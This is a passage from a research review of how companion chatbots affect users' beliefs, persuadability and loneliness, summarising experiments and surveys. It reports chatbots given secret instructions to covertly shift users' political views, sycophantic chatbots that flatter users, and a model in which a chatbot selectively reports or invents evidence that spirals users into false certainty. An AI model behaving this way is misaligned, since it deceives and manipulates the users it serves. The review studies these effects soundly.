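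One small experiment suggests the opposite. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), about 50 people discussed moral questions with a chatbot that tried to shift their judgments, and also had a neutral conversation. The difference between the two conditions was slightly larger after two weeks than straight after the chat, but with so few people, that increase could easily be chance.

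A companion user might have the same conversation many times. If a chatbot added 10 points every month, and 40% of the total remained by the next conversation, the effect would level off at about 17 points. That figure assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful once a person has heard the arguments. Daily conversations could produce a larger total because less would fade between them. Only trials with repeated sessions can show what happens. *Talk2AI* (2026) describes a dataset that may help, with 770 Italian adults who each took part in four waves of persuasive conversations.

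### From paid strangers to companion users

In these experiments, researchers pay people to discuss an assigned topic with an unfamiliar chatbot that pursues a goal in every message. Companion users choose their own topics, and a companion usually has no opinion to promote. These differences suggest that the experiments overstate how much a companion would change beliefs. However, they could understate it if people are more open to a chatbot they know and like.

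Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested several of these differences at once in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built an assistant resembling ChatGPT and paid American voters to use it for four weeks to get them used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to use either the ordinary assistant or a version with secret instructions for eight more weeks. That version argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.

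After eight weeks, the secret arguments had shifted opinions by 0.034 SD (interval 0.00 to 0.07), and weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing. At the end of the study, some users of the ordinary assistant had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly, and their opinions shifted by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much.

The secret version had a smaller effect partly because four in ten people who used it never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app. The instructions raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 SD among those people, which is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Much of the remaining difference is probably because the secret version's remarks about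 basic income were shorter, at about 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one.

The familiar assistant was more persuasive when the researchers paid participants to discuss a topic with it. During the first four weeks, that topic was social media. A version that presented social media favourably shifted attitudes by 0.17 SD compared with a balanced version, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. Assigning a topic therefore accounts for much of the persuasive effect found in the standard experiment.

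Chatbots also persuade shoppers less when they hide their aim. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61% of participants picked a sponsored product when a chatbot promoted it, compared with 41% when the chatbot was instructed to conceal its intent. That was still well above the 22% who picked a sponsored product from ordinary search results.

These results are reassuring about the risk of a company slipping political opinions into casual conversation, but less so about the subjects companion users bring up themselves. Someone who talks every evening about whether their partner respects them gives the chatbot a chance each time to influence that belief, and its replies can be as long as an openly persuasive argument. None of the main experiments measured beliefs of this kind. A companion can affect them even if it isn't designed to persuade, because it may simply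 agree with whatever the user already thinks.

### Whether a bond makes a chatbot more persuasive

In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about research at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen argues that a system could use its rapport with someone to persuade them more effectively, and that influence accumulates over time. This is plausible, because people tell a confidant what worries them and may question its advice less than a stranger's. Hackenburg and colleagues list as a limitation that their experiments involved only strangers, and note that text messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective.

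Some evidence suggests that trust in AI makes chatbots more persuasive. When Costello and colleagues pooled their 2026 experiments, people moved 5.4 points further in the direction the chatbot argued for each SD of trust in AI. Frequent AI users moved less. Many companion users probably both trust AI and use it often, so it is hard to say whether they would be easier or harder to persuade than other people. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less successful at talking people out of economic misconceptions when they saw it as politically biased. This finding is about distrust, so it does not establish that affection for a chatbot makes it more persuasive.

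In the eight-week trial, the secret arguments shifted the views of people who trusted the assistant by 0.060 SD and those of everyone else by 0.021 SD, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. The trial was also a weak test of a bond's effect, because four weeks of planning trips and checking facts raised average trust only from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The chatbot that argued openly at the end was built into the survey, so Velez and colleagues did not compare an open argument from a familiar chatbot with the same argument from an unfamiliar one.

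*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested conversations more like those people have with companion chatbots. It had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on five consecutive days. With each session, closeness to the chatbot rose by 0.15 points and reported willingness to take its advice rose by 0.08 points. People felt no closer to a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions than to one that didn't. Both increases are consistent with the idea that a bond makes people easier to influence. But participants also came to see the chatbot as more competent, which could equally explain why they became more willing to take its advice.

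*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) suggests that a chatbot's competence matters more than its warmth in changing what people believe. In an experiment, the researchers told 407 British participants about an invented city that needed flood barriers and showed them a budget recommended by experts. A chatbot then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. The researchers varied whether the chatbot was warm, with greetings, praise and emojis, and whether it related its argument to the participant's job or hobbies.

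The plain, neutral chatbot reduced confidence in the experts most. Adding only warmth or only personal references weakened this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale, but a chatbot with both was roughly as persuasive as the plain one. People who thought the chatbot was competent lost more confidence in the experts, while those who felt emotionally secure with it lost less. The researchers measured trust after the conversation, so being persuaded may have raised people's opinion of the chatbot's competence.

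Warmth made no detectable difference to what people decided. In every version, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the chat. This is evidence against the claim that a friendly tone is enough to persuade people. However, a few compliments and emojis are very different from months of companionship, and people want an expert more than a friend when the subject is a flood budget. The experiment therefore doesn't show what effect a long relationship would have.

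*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) reports an experiment on eating habits in which some participants first had a brief icebreaker conversation to build rapport. In some versions, a second AI agent joined the discussion. The icebreaker increased attitude change only when the second agent also appeared to be persuaded, so the effect may have come from people following the group.

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to a close or distant relationship with a chatbot and then had the same chatbot make the same argument to both groups. It is plausible that a close relationship makes a chatbot more persuasive, but the direct evidence is weak.

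Companionship may also change some beliefs without any argument from the chatbot. In the study by Akbulut and colleagues, participants asked a chatbot for advice over five days. Afterward, they rated seeking friendship from chatbots as more acceptable, by almost half a point on the rating scale. Everyone in that study used a chatbot, so some of the change may have come from answering the same questions twice. In their month-long trial, Kirk and colleagues also found that people's beliefs about whether AI is conscious changed.

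## Testing what agreeable chatbots do to beliefs people already hold

A companion chatbot can strengthen the views of someone who is already angry with a friend just by agreeing that the friend behaved badly. Because companion users choose the subject, agreement may affect them more than deliberate persuasion does.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 11 leading models for personal advice and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The team also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. Strangers on Reddit may be harsher than a friend would be. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply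 to a critic, the team concedes that no single human comparison is right, but argues that people with no stake in a dispute are a fair one because many users see AI as a neutral outsider.

Companions may agree with users even more than assistants do because companies design them to be warm. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) that warmth can make models more likely to agree. They asked each model the same questions with and without a mistaken opinion from the user, and counted how often the opinion changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

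### Quarrels with other people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dilemma from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot instructed to approve or disapprove of their actions. Everyone then rated how much they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising. The table shows how approving replies changed these ratings compared with disapproving ones, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

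| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, with a reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants who had received disapproval were also more likely to apologise or admit fault when they wrote a message to the other person (75%, compared with 50% of those who had received approval). Neither a warm tone nor attributing the reply to a person made a detectable difference to either rating.

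These effects are large for a single exchange, but the comparison chatbot disapproved of the user, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of approval from the effect of criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

In a later study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did build a neutral chatbot, using a second model to strip affirming language from its replies. They had 1,099 people discuss a conflict with either this chatbot or a sycophantic one. After one conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more than the neutral group did, and were no less able to see that person's side. This does not contradict the earlier result, because blaming someone else is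 different from feeling in the right. But it suggests that criticism from Cheng and colleagues' comparison chatbot may account for a good part of the effect they found.

It is also unclear whether the change in the live chats was for the worse. The researchers asked for ambiguous conflicts and heard only one side of each, so some of the participants who became less willing to apologise may have done nothing wrong.

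### Political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, used a better set of comparisons. In their first experiment, 1,083 Americans talked to GPT-4o, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. Three groups discussed gun control with a chatbot that validated their view, challenged it or had no special instructions. A control group chatted about cats and dogs.

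Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the validating chatbot made opinions 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised people's certainty by 4.04 points. The challenging chatbot made opinions 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. GPT-4o without special instructions did not make them significantly more extreme, contrary to the researchers' prediction. These effects are much smaller than the shift of roughly 9 points in policy views that chatbots produce when they argue a case. The difference is partly to be expected, because people who already hold a view have less room to move further towards it.

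A second experiment, with 1,019 people, extended the design to abortion, immigration and healthcare. Sycophantic chatbots both supply facts that support the user's view and tell users they are right, and a third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested these behaviours separately. Opinions became more extreme with a chatbot that supplied supporting facts than with one that supplied opposing facts. When the chatbots gave no facts, validating users or disagreeing with them made no difference to how extreme their opinions became. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

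A companion that only offers sympathy might therefore do little to entrench a political opinion. This result is harder to apply to private matters. If Dana, the invented user from earlier, complains about her sister, the chatbot has only the facts she chose to tell it, and it can build a one-sided case from them without looking anything up.

### Advice that brings people closer together

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the fear that agreeable chatbots entrench people's existing beliefs. In the study, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much of a sum to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or went straight to their final choice.

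The AI was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 SD closer together than those who had no chat. When Conlon and Schwardmann told the AI to be even more sycophantic, this convergence shrank, but people did not end up further apart than without a chat. They also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the ordinary AI to drive people apart.

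Conlon and Schwardmann think that participants extracted useful information from the advice and allowed for its slant. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary AI made choices 0.12 SD more accurate. People who used AI at least weekly also converged more than others, which fits the idea that users learn from experience to discount an AI's agreement.

An AI has a good deal of information about investing that the participant may lack, but all its information about Dana's sister comes from Dana, so it has less to correct her with. The experiment is good evidence that sycophantic advice doesn't always entrench people's beliefs, but its tasks are very different from the conversations users have with a confidant.

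### Why people like being agreed with

Participants in most of these experiments preferred the agreeable chatbot. In the study by Cheng and colleagues, those who received approval from the chatbot rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more and were about 13% more willing to use it again. The "dependence" in the paper's title means this willingness to return, not emotional dependence.

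Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

People also have trouble recognising sycophancy. Rathje and colleagues found that participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Stanford University (2026) suggests that neutral, academic wording hides sycophancy. In one example, a user asked whether he was wrong to pretend to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The AI replied that his actions seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

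People seem to prefer agreement to neutrality or criticism, but only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. This is compatible with a preference for agreement, because the ordinary AI already took the user's side.

### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

Suppose Dana wonders whether her oldest friend is avoiding her and puts the odds at 1 to 9, a 10% chance. She mentions the idea to her companion chatbot, which agrees that it looks that way, and she treats this as doubling the odds. If this happens on five evenings, the odds rise to 32 to 9, and Dana is about 78% sure (32 ÷ 41).

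Dana would be right to double her odds each time the chatbot agreed if it were twice as likely to agree when her friend was avoiding her as when her friend wasn't. But a chatbot that always agrees does so whether or not the friend is avoiding her, so its agreement is not evidence. Her estimate should still be 10% after five evenings.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, prove a more general version of this point. If a chatbot generates examples to fit a user's hypothesis and the user mistakes them for independent evidence, she becomes more confident in the hypothesis without getting closer to the truth. This happens even if she is unbiased and has no wish for the hypothesis to be true.

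One experiment showed 557 people the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to guess the rule behind them, which was that all the numbers were even. A common guess is that the numbers go up by two, and a chatbot that responds with 8, 10, 12 confirms this guess without revealing that it is too narrow. When an ordinary GPT-5.1 chose the further examples, 5.9% of participants found the rule, compared with 29.5% when the examples were random sets of even numbers. Participants did no worse with a version instructed to praise them than with the ordinary one, as 11.8% found the rule. The choice of examples evidently mattered more than flattery. However, people in the random group were the most likely to leave before the end, which may have skewed the comparison.

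### A model of a belief spiral

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, modelled a whole conversation of this kind to see how often it ends in confident error. An "ideal Bayesian" is someone who changes her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. In the model, she wants to know whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. They are safe, but she starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

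1. The user voices one of the two opinions, at random but in proportion to her belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks at two new pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the wrong way.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. If it is being impartial, it picks at random and reports truthfully. If it is being sycophantic, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, and invents it if necessary.
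4. The user updates her belief as if the chatbot were impartial, and the next round begins.

The chatbot only supports what the user said last. It has no goal of convincing her of anything, but its reply makes her more likely to say the same thing next time.

Each report multiplies the odds of the claim it supports by 1.5 (0.6 ÷ 0.4). To become 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, the user needs to hear twelve more reports of danger than of safety. Chandra and colleagues call this outcome a "catastrophic delusional spiral", although it is not a delusion in the psychiatric sense.

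The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each at every level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, the user became 99% confident in a false claim about vaccines in fewer than 1% of conversations, when the evidence she saw happened to be misleading. With a chatbot that was always sycophantic, she became that confident in half of conversations. Its replies contained no information about vaccines and only amplified the opinion she happened to voice first. Making even one reply in ten sycophantic raised the rate significantly.

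The user in this version reasons perfectly but wrongly assumes that the chatbot chooses its evidence impartially, and she has no other source of information. A real person could ask a doctor or a friend, though an isolated person might do so less often. The exact rates depend on settings that the researchers chose for plausibility, so they don't predict how many real users will spiral. The model shows that a spiral doesn't require stupidity, mental illness or wishful thinking.

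### What truthfulness and warnings can fix

Chandra and colleagues next barred the chatbot from inventing evidence. This made spirals rarer, but they still became more common as sycophancy increased, because a truthful chatbot can choose which facts to mention.

Suppose the chatbot in the model is always sycophantic but never lies. In 64% of rounds, at least one of the two pieces of evidence points to vaccines being dangerous, so a user who says they are dangerous hears support for that view 64% of the time, compared with 40% with an impartial chatbot. If she says they are safe, she hears evidence of danger only when both pieces point that way, which is 16% of the time. While she is undecided, she hears evidence of danger 40% of the time on average, and she tends to drift towards the truth. But once she is more than about 71% sure that vaccines are dangerous, most of what she hears supports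 that view, and her false belief tends to strengthen.

The researchers also modelled a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how sycophantic it is from its replies. This user spiralled much less often, but still more often than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. At higher levels, she noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the chatbot. Sycophantic chatbots that told the truth were harder for her to detect and misled her more often than those that made things up.

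The remaining danger is small for a user who starts undecided and correctly understands how the chatbot works. Probability theory implies that she will become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she thinks possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a small increase in risk matters when a billion people use chatbots.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about a real conflict. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Others saw a banner that also said this could harm their relationships and wellbeing. Both banners lowered trust in the chatbot, by 0.11 to 0.18 SD, but neither detectably changed how right people felt they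 were or how willing they were to repair the relationship. A banner saying only that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect on any measure.

This doesn't prove that warnings are useless. The researchers decided in advance that the smallest reduction worth caring about was 0.15 SD. The banner that mentioned harm reduced people's feeling of being in the right by an estimated 0.09 SD, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.20, so a worthwhile benefit remains possible. For willingness to repair, the same banner's interval rules out a worthwhile benefit. Still, people followed the chatbot's lead about as much even though they trusted it less. One explanation the researchers offer is that feeling understood influences people regardless of what they think of the source, and neither banner reduced that feeling.

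### Three weeks of agreement

If agreement compounds as it does in the model, people should become more certain over repeated conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues, who built the neutral chatbot, ran the main experiment on this question. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics where the user might be making a mistake, so that approval could be harmful.

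Repeated sessions with the sycophantic chatbot barely changed people's beliefs. Compared with the neutral group, its users were no more certain of their views, no less intellectually humble and no more inclined to rate themselves above the average person. Their certainty did not rise from session to session either. Repeated sessions are a stronger test than any single conversation, and most measures of distorted judgment showed no effect.

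However, it does not closely test the spiral. Participants chose from 16 topics, so the chatbot may not have endorsed the same belief twice, and it had no memory of earlier sessions. Dana, by contrast, might talk to the companion about the same friend every night for a year.

The sycophantic chatbot made people slightly less satisfied with their real-life social contact, although they spent as much time with others. They rated their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. This difference is small, about 0.2 SD, and the researchers had labelled the measure exploratory. By the end, people were almost as inclined to take personal problems to the sycophantic chatbot as to friends and family. This shift was no larger among people with weak social networks, which is slight evidence against the idea that isolated users are especially at risk.

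Feeling understood by the chatbot was the only response that increased over the sessions. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of AI-associated delusions, proposes that this feeling may make people accept what a chatbot says, whatever the content. Nobody has tested this idea in people who already have a bond with a companion, because every experiment in this section gave participants a chatbot chosen by the researchers. The longest experiment lasted three weeks, and none used an outcome that could identify a clinical delusion. Chat records from people who did develop delusions fit a spiral better than the experimental results do. In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), user and chatbot amplified each other's false beliefs, but those records come from people selected because something had gone wrong.

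## Reading surveys and chat records of existing users

Most surveys of existing users of companion chatbots collect answers from each person only once. Comparing their answers with those of non-users can be badly misleading, because the two groups may have differed before anyone used a chatbot.

Suppose that 300 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely, and that using a companion chatbot has no effect on anybody. Lonely people have more reason to try one, so 40% of them use one, compared with 10% of the other 700.

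| | Lonely | Not lonely | Share who are lonely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 120 | 70 | 63% |
| Non-users | 180 | 630 | 22% |

Anyone who surveyed this town would find that users are almost three times as likely to be lonely as non-users. Even if the chatbot ended the loneliness of 30 of the 120 lonely users, it would still look harmful, because 47% of users would still be lonely, more than double the rate among non-users.

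Selection can also make a chatbot look better than it is. If people who dislike a companion app delete it within weeks, a survey of those who remain will find mostly satisfied users.

### Companionship and wellbeing on Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for over a month, half of them for more than a year. Of these, 237 also donated chat records, containing 4,664 sessions. The paper, *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, has since been published in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

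The researchers identified companionship in three ways. They asked people to pick their main purpose from four options, they had a language model classify people's own descriptions of their favourite chatbot, and they had models summarise and classify the donated sessions. The table shows how each measure related to wellbeing, after adjusting for age, gender, relationship status, and how long and how intensively people had used the app. Negative numbers mean lower wellbeing.

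| Sign of companionship | How common it was | Coefficient for wellbeing (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Chose it as main purpose | 11.8% of users | −0.48 (−0.70 to −0.25) |
| Described the chatbot as a friend, partner or similar | 51.0% of users | −0.32 (−0.47 to −0.17) |
| Share of donated sessions that involved companionship | 92.9% of donors had at least one | −0.27 (−0.46 to −0.09) |

All three measures agree on the direction, which is reassuring because each has different faults. But selection would produce the same result. Three of the six wellbeing questions covered loneliness, social support and belonging, and people who are lonely or lack support or belonging have the most reason to look for a companion. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that low wellbeing may lead to companionship use.

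Different measures give very different estimates of how common companionship is. Someone who acts out a romance with a fictional character may sincerely call it entertainment, and 53% of those who chose entertainment as their main purpose still described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "emotional support". *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a one-year follow-up of Character.AI users, replaced the choice of one main purpose with a separate rating for each purpose.

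The donated records correct the survey answers here, but they are biased because donors chose which conversations to share. Romantic role-play in the records may also be part of a story rather than a relationship.

In the full sample, people who used Character.AI more intensively reported higher wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues also report that the link between companionship and low wellbeing was stronger among intensive users. This is because wellbeing was 0.30 higher for each additional unit of intensity among people with other main purposes, but barely differed with intensity among those who mainly wanted companionship (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01). Intensive companionship users therefore reported about the same wellbeing as light companionship users.

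More worryingly, among people who mainly wanted companionship, those more willing to share private thoughts with chatbots reported lower wellbeing, by about 0.30 for each unit increase in willingness. This may be because people in distress have more to disclose. In the donated chats, 18% of the conversations with highly personal disclosures touched on suicidal thoughts. The disclosure therefore need not have caused the distress.

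Both patterns depend on the roughly 130 people who chose companionship as their main purpose. The researchers could not detect either pattern when they instead used people's own descriptions of their chatbots.

In the same data, users with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots and disclosed more to them. But companionship use was associated with lower wellbeing to about the same degree whatever the size of a user's social circle, and a further test ruled out any difference large enough for the researchers to consider meaningful. On this evidence, companionship from chatbots neither made up for a lack of friends nor did more damage to people who had few.

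Zhang and colleagues found that having more close ties was less strongly linked to wellbeing among intensive users of any kind. They suggest that intensive use may weaken the benefits of friendship. The same result can also be read as showing that intensive use is linked to higher wellbeing particularly among people with few close ties.

### What statistical controls can and cannot repair

Researchers try to remove selection by using statistical controls to compare users with non-users who are alike in other respects. In the invented town, they would need to control for how lonely each person was before the chatbot arrived. Everyone who was lonely then is still lonely, with or without the chatbot, and nobody else has become lonely, so the difference between users and non-users disappears when we compare people who started out equally lonely. A one-time survey doesn't allow this comparison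 because it measures loneliness only after people have started using the chatbot.

Researchers therefore control for stand-ins such as age, personality or living alone, but these remove only part of the problem. Suppose Dana, the invented user from earlier, has a neighbour of the same age who also lives alone but doesn't use a chatbot. A researcher who controls for age and household would treat them as identical. But if Dana has just divorced, she may be both lonelier than her neighbour and more likely to download a companion chatbot. The researcher can't adjust for the divorce if the survey didn't ask about it.

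Controls can also hide harm that the chatbot causes. If the chatbot led Dana to see her friends less often, and this made her lonelier, then comparing her with non-users who see their friends just as rarely would miss that harm.

This second problem affects the best-known survey to find no direct link between use and loneliness. In *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) surveyed 404 people, mostly Americans, who used companion chatbots at least weekly. People who had longer sessions were slightly lonelier (a correlation of 0.10), but those who used the chatbots more often were not. After the researchers added controls, people whose sessions were one standard deviation longer were only 0.06 standard deviations lonelier, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

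However, the controls included social network size and problematic chatbot use, either of which longer sessions might affect. The researchers did find a small indirect link of 0.02 SD, in which people with longer sessions had more problematic use, and people with more problematic use were lonelier. But loneliness could also be the cause, if it makes use harder to control. The estimate for session length is also imprecise, with an interval from about −0.02 to 0.14, which doesn't exclude a link as large as the original one.

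In the survey, session length was a poor predictor of loneliness. Neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood) and a small social network were both far more strongly linked to it. Everyone in the sample used a companion, so the survey cannot show whether they would have been better off without one.

The choice of controls also matters in the Character.AI data. When Zhang and colleagues controlled for the number of close ties instead of intensity of use, the coefficient for people who mainly wanted companionship shrank from −0.48 to −0.22, and its interval almost reached zero. A lack of close ties may explain part of the original gap, or companionship use may have reduced those ties. The coefficient based on chat records stayed at −0.27.

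### Surveys with favourable results

*Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika for more than a month. Thirty of them (3%) wrote, without being asked about it, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One believed that it had at least once been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life".

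Smaller benefits were common. About half of the students valued Replika as a friend or companion, 18% described something like therapy, and 24% described positive changes in their lives, such as handling stress better. 37% reported no benefit. Among students outside the group of thirty, 23% reported that Replika had stimulated their relationships with people, 8% reported that it had displaced them, and 69% reported neither.

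Nobody prompted the thirty students, so others with the same experience may not have mentioned it. But Maples and colleagues recruited from a list of app users and required a month of use, so they would have missed people who tried Replika in a crisis, found it useless and left. They warn that selection bias may have inflated the positive findings. They also had no comparison group, so they could not tell how many of the thirty would have survived without Replika.

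The data are from late 2021, when Replika combined a language model with scripts by clinical psychologists and referred users who mentioned suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Its successors may respond differently. The students' accounts are still good evidence that a companion can help some people in a crisis, but they don't show how often it helps or makes matters worse.

*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, by Chen, Yang and Chang, reports a 2026 survey of 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China. The 168 people who used AI for companionship were less lonely than non-users. On the three-question UCLA loneliness scale, which runs from 3 to 9, they scored 1.18 points lower (interval 0.89 to 1.46) after adjustment for health, household and digital circumstances. The difference was 1.61 points among people with few human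 ties and 0.67 among those with many.

These differences are probably too large for the chatbot to be the only cause. Selection may work differently at this age. An older person who starts talking to an AI may be unusually curious or have a grandchild who set it up. The researchers could adjust for such factors only roughly, and they didn't draw a random sample.

In a 2026 survey of Japanese adults by Nakagomi and colleagues, companion use was associated with higher wellbeing, and the association was again strongest among people who reported high loneliness. This is how Liu and colleagues describe the survey in their study of dependence among Chinese users. The pattern is consistent with companions helping most when people have little human company, but it would also appear if the lonely people who tried a companion had more energy and hope than those who didn't.

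The Guangzhou and Character.AI results may be compatible because the studies compared different groups. Chen and colleagues compared users with non-users, while Zhang and colleagues compared people who wanted companionship with people who used the same app for other purposes. Both results could be right if companionship users are lonelier than other Character.AI users but less lonely than they would be without the app. Selection alone could also explain both results.

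In Guangzhou, dependence and use had opposite associations with loneliness. Among the 168 users, each additional point on the dependence scale was associated with 0.75 points more loneliness, after adjusting for how often people used the AI. Lonely people may depend on the AI more, or depending on it may make them lonelier. In either case, a survey that records only whether people use a companion would miss the users who are doing worst.

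It is less clear whether loneliness itself makes dependence more likely. In the Chinese survey by Liu and colleagues, people were more dependent on a chatbot if it satisfied their psychological needs, and this link was stronger among lonely people. But the difference did not appear among users of dedicated companion and role-play apps, where one would most expect it.

### Sorting users into types

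Several teams have sorted users into types to find out whether companion chatbots help some people and harm others. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes divided their 404 users into seven types, two of which had similarly high levels of problematic use but different social lives. The "fulfilled dependent users" (18% of the sample) were less lonely than average and had adequate social ties, while the "lonely moderate users" (14%) were lonely and preferred chatbots to people.

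This contrast is a reason not to assume that every heavy user is harmed. However, the researchers used loneliness to help form the groups, so the groups were bound to differ in loneliness. The groups also overlapped heavily. On a standard measure of separation, which runs from −1 to 1, they scored −0.04, meaning that users were on average no closer to their own group than to the nearest other one. The seven types are better understood as rough descriptions of common combinations of characteristics than as distinct kinds of people.

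Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, sorted people by their relationship with the AI instead of by how lonely they were. They reanalysed a survey of 467 British and American adults who talked with AI socially, three-quarters of whom used general-purpose chatbots. They found five groups along a gradual scale, from people who treated the AI as a useful object to people with an intimate bond. Practical and emotional motives often went together. Some people had a deep bond without believing that the AI had a mind.

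People in the more intimate groups felt much more cared for and connected, but the groups differed little in loneliness. Sahandi and Banks suggest that AI may meet an immediate need for connection without making up for a lack of human relationships. That is plausible, since a person can enjoy talking to a chatbot every evening and still want a friend. The small differences in loneliness are also evidence against the idea that the loneliest people form the closest bonds. But the study had no earlier measurements, so it could not show whether anyone had become more or less lonely since the bond began.

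### What ChatGPT's records add

Survey answers depend on what people notice about themselves and are willing to admit. Companies can compare those answers with actual conversations, but outside researchers rarely can because the conversations are private, as Lindahl (2026) points out in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*.

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used both surveys and chat records in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to find emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or ChatGPT using a pet name. No human read the conversations. They focused on ChatGPT's voice mode and compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. They also linked 4,076 survey responses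 to the respondents' records.

*Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, found no emotional cues in the vast majority of conversations. Even among heavy users, only a small group regularly had emotional conversations, and people in that group were more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend. Studying voice mode probably made emotional use look more common than it is, because in an earlier sample most of the cues were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text.

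Power users and ordinary users gave broadly similar survey answers about their relationship with ChatGPT, but the power users' conversations contained more emotional cues of almost every kind. People may underestimate how emotional their conversations are, or the most attached users may not have answered the survey. It appeared as a pop-up on ChatGPT's website, so it may have missed people who mainly used voice mode, which was at first available only on phones.

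ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users at the time, so if just 1% of them relied on it emotionally, that would be over 4 million people. If each of them became lonelier by half an SD, average loneliness across all users would rise by only 0.005 SD, which no ordinary survey could detect. To find such harm, researchers have to identify the heavy emotional users and study them separately.

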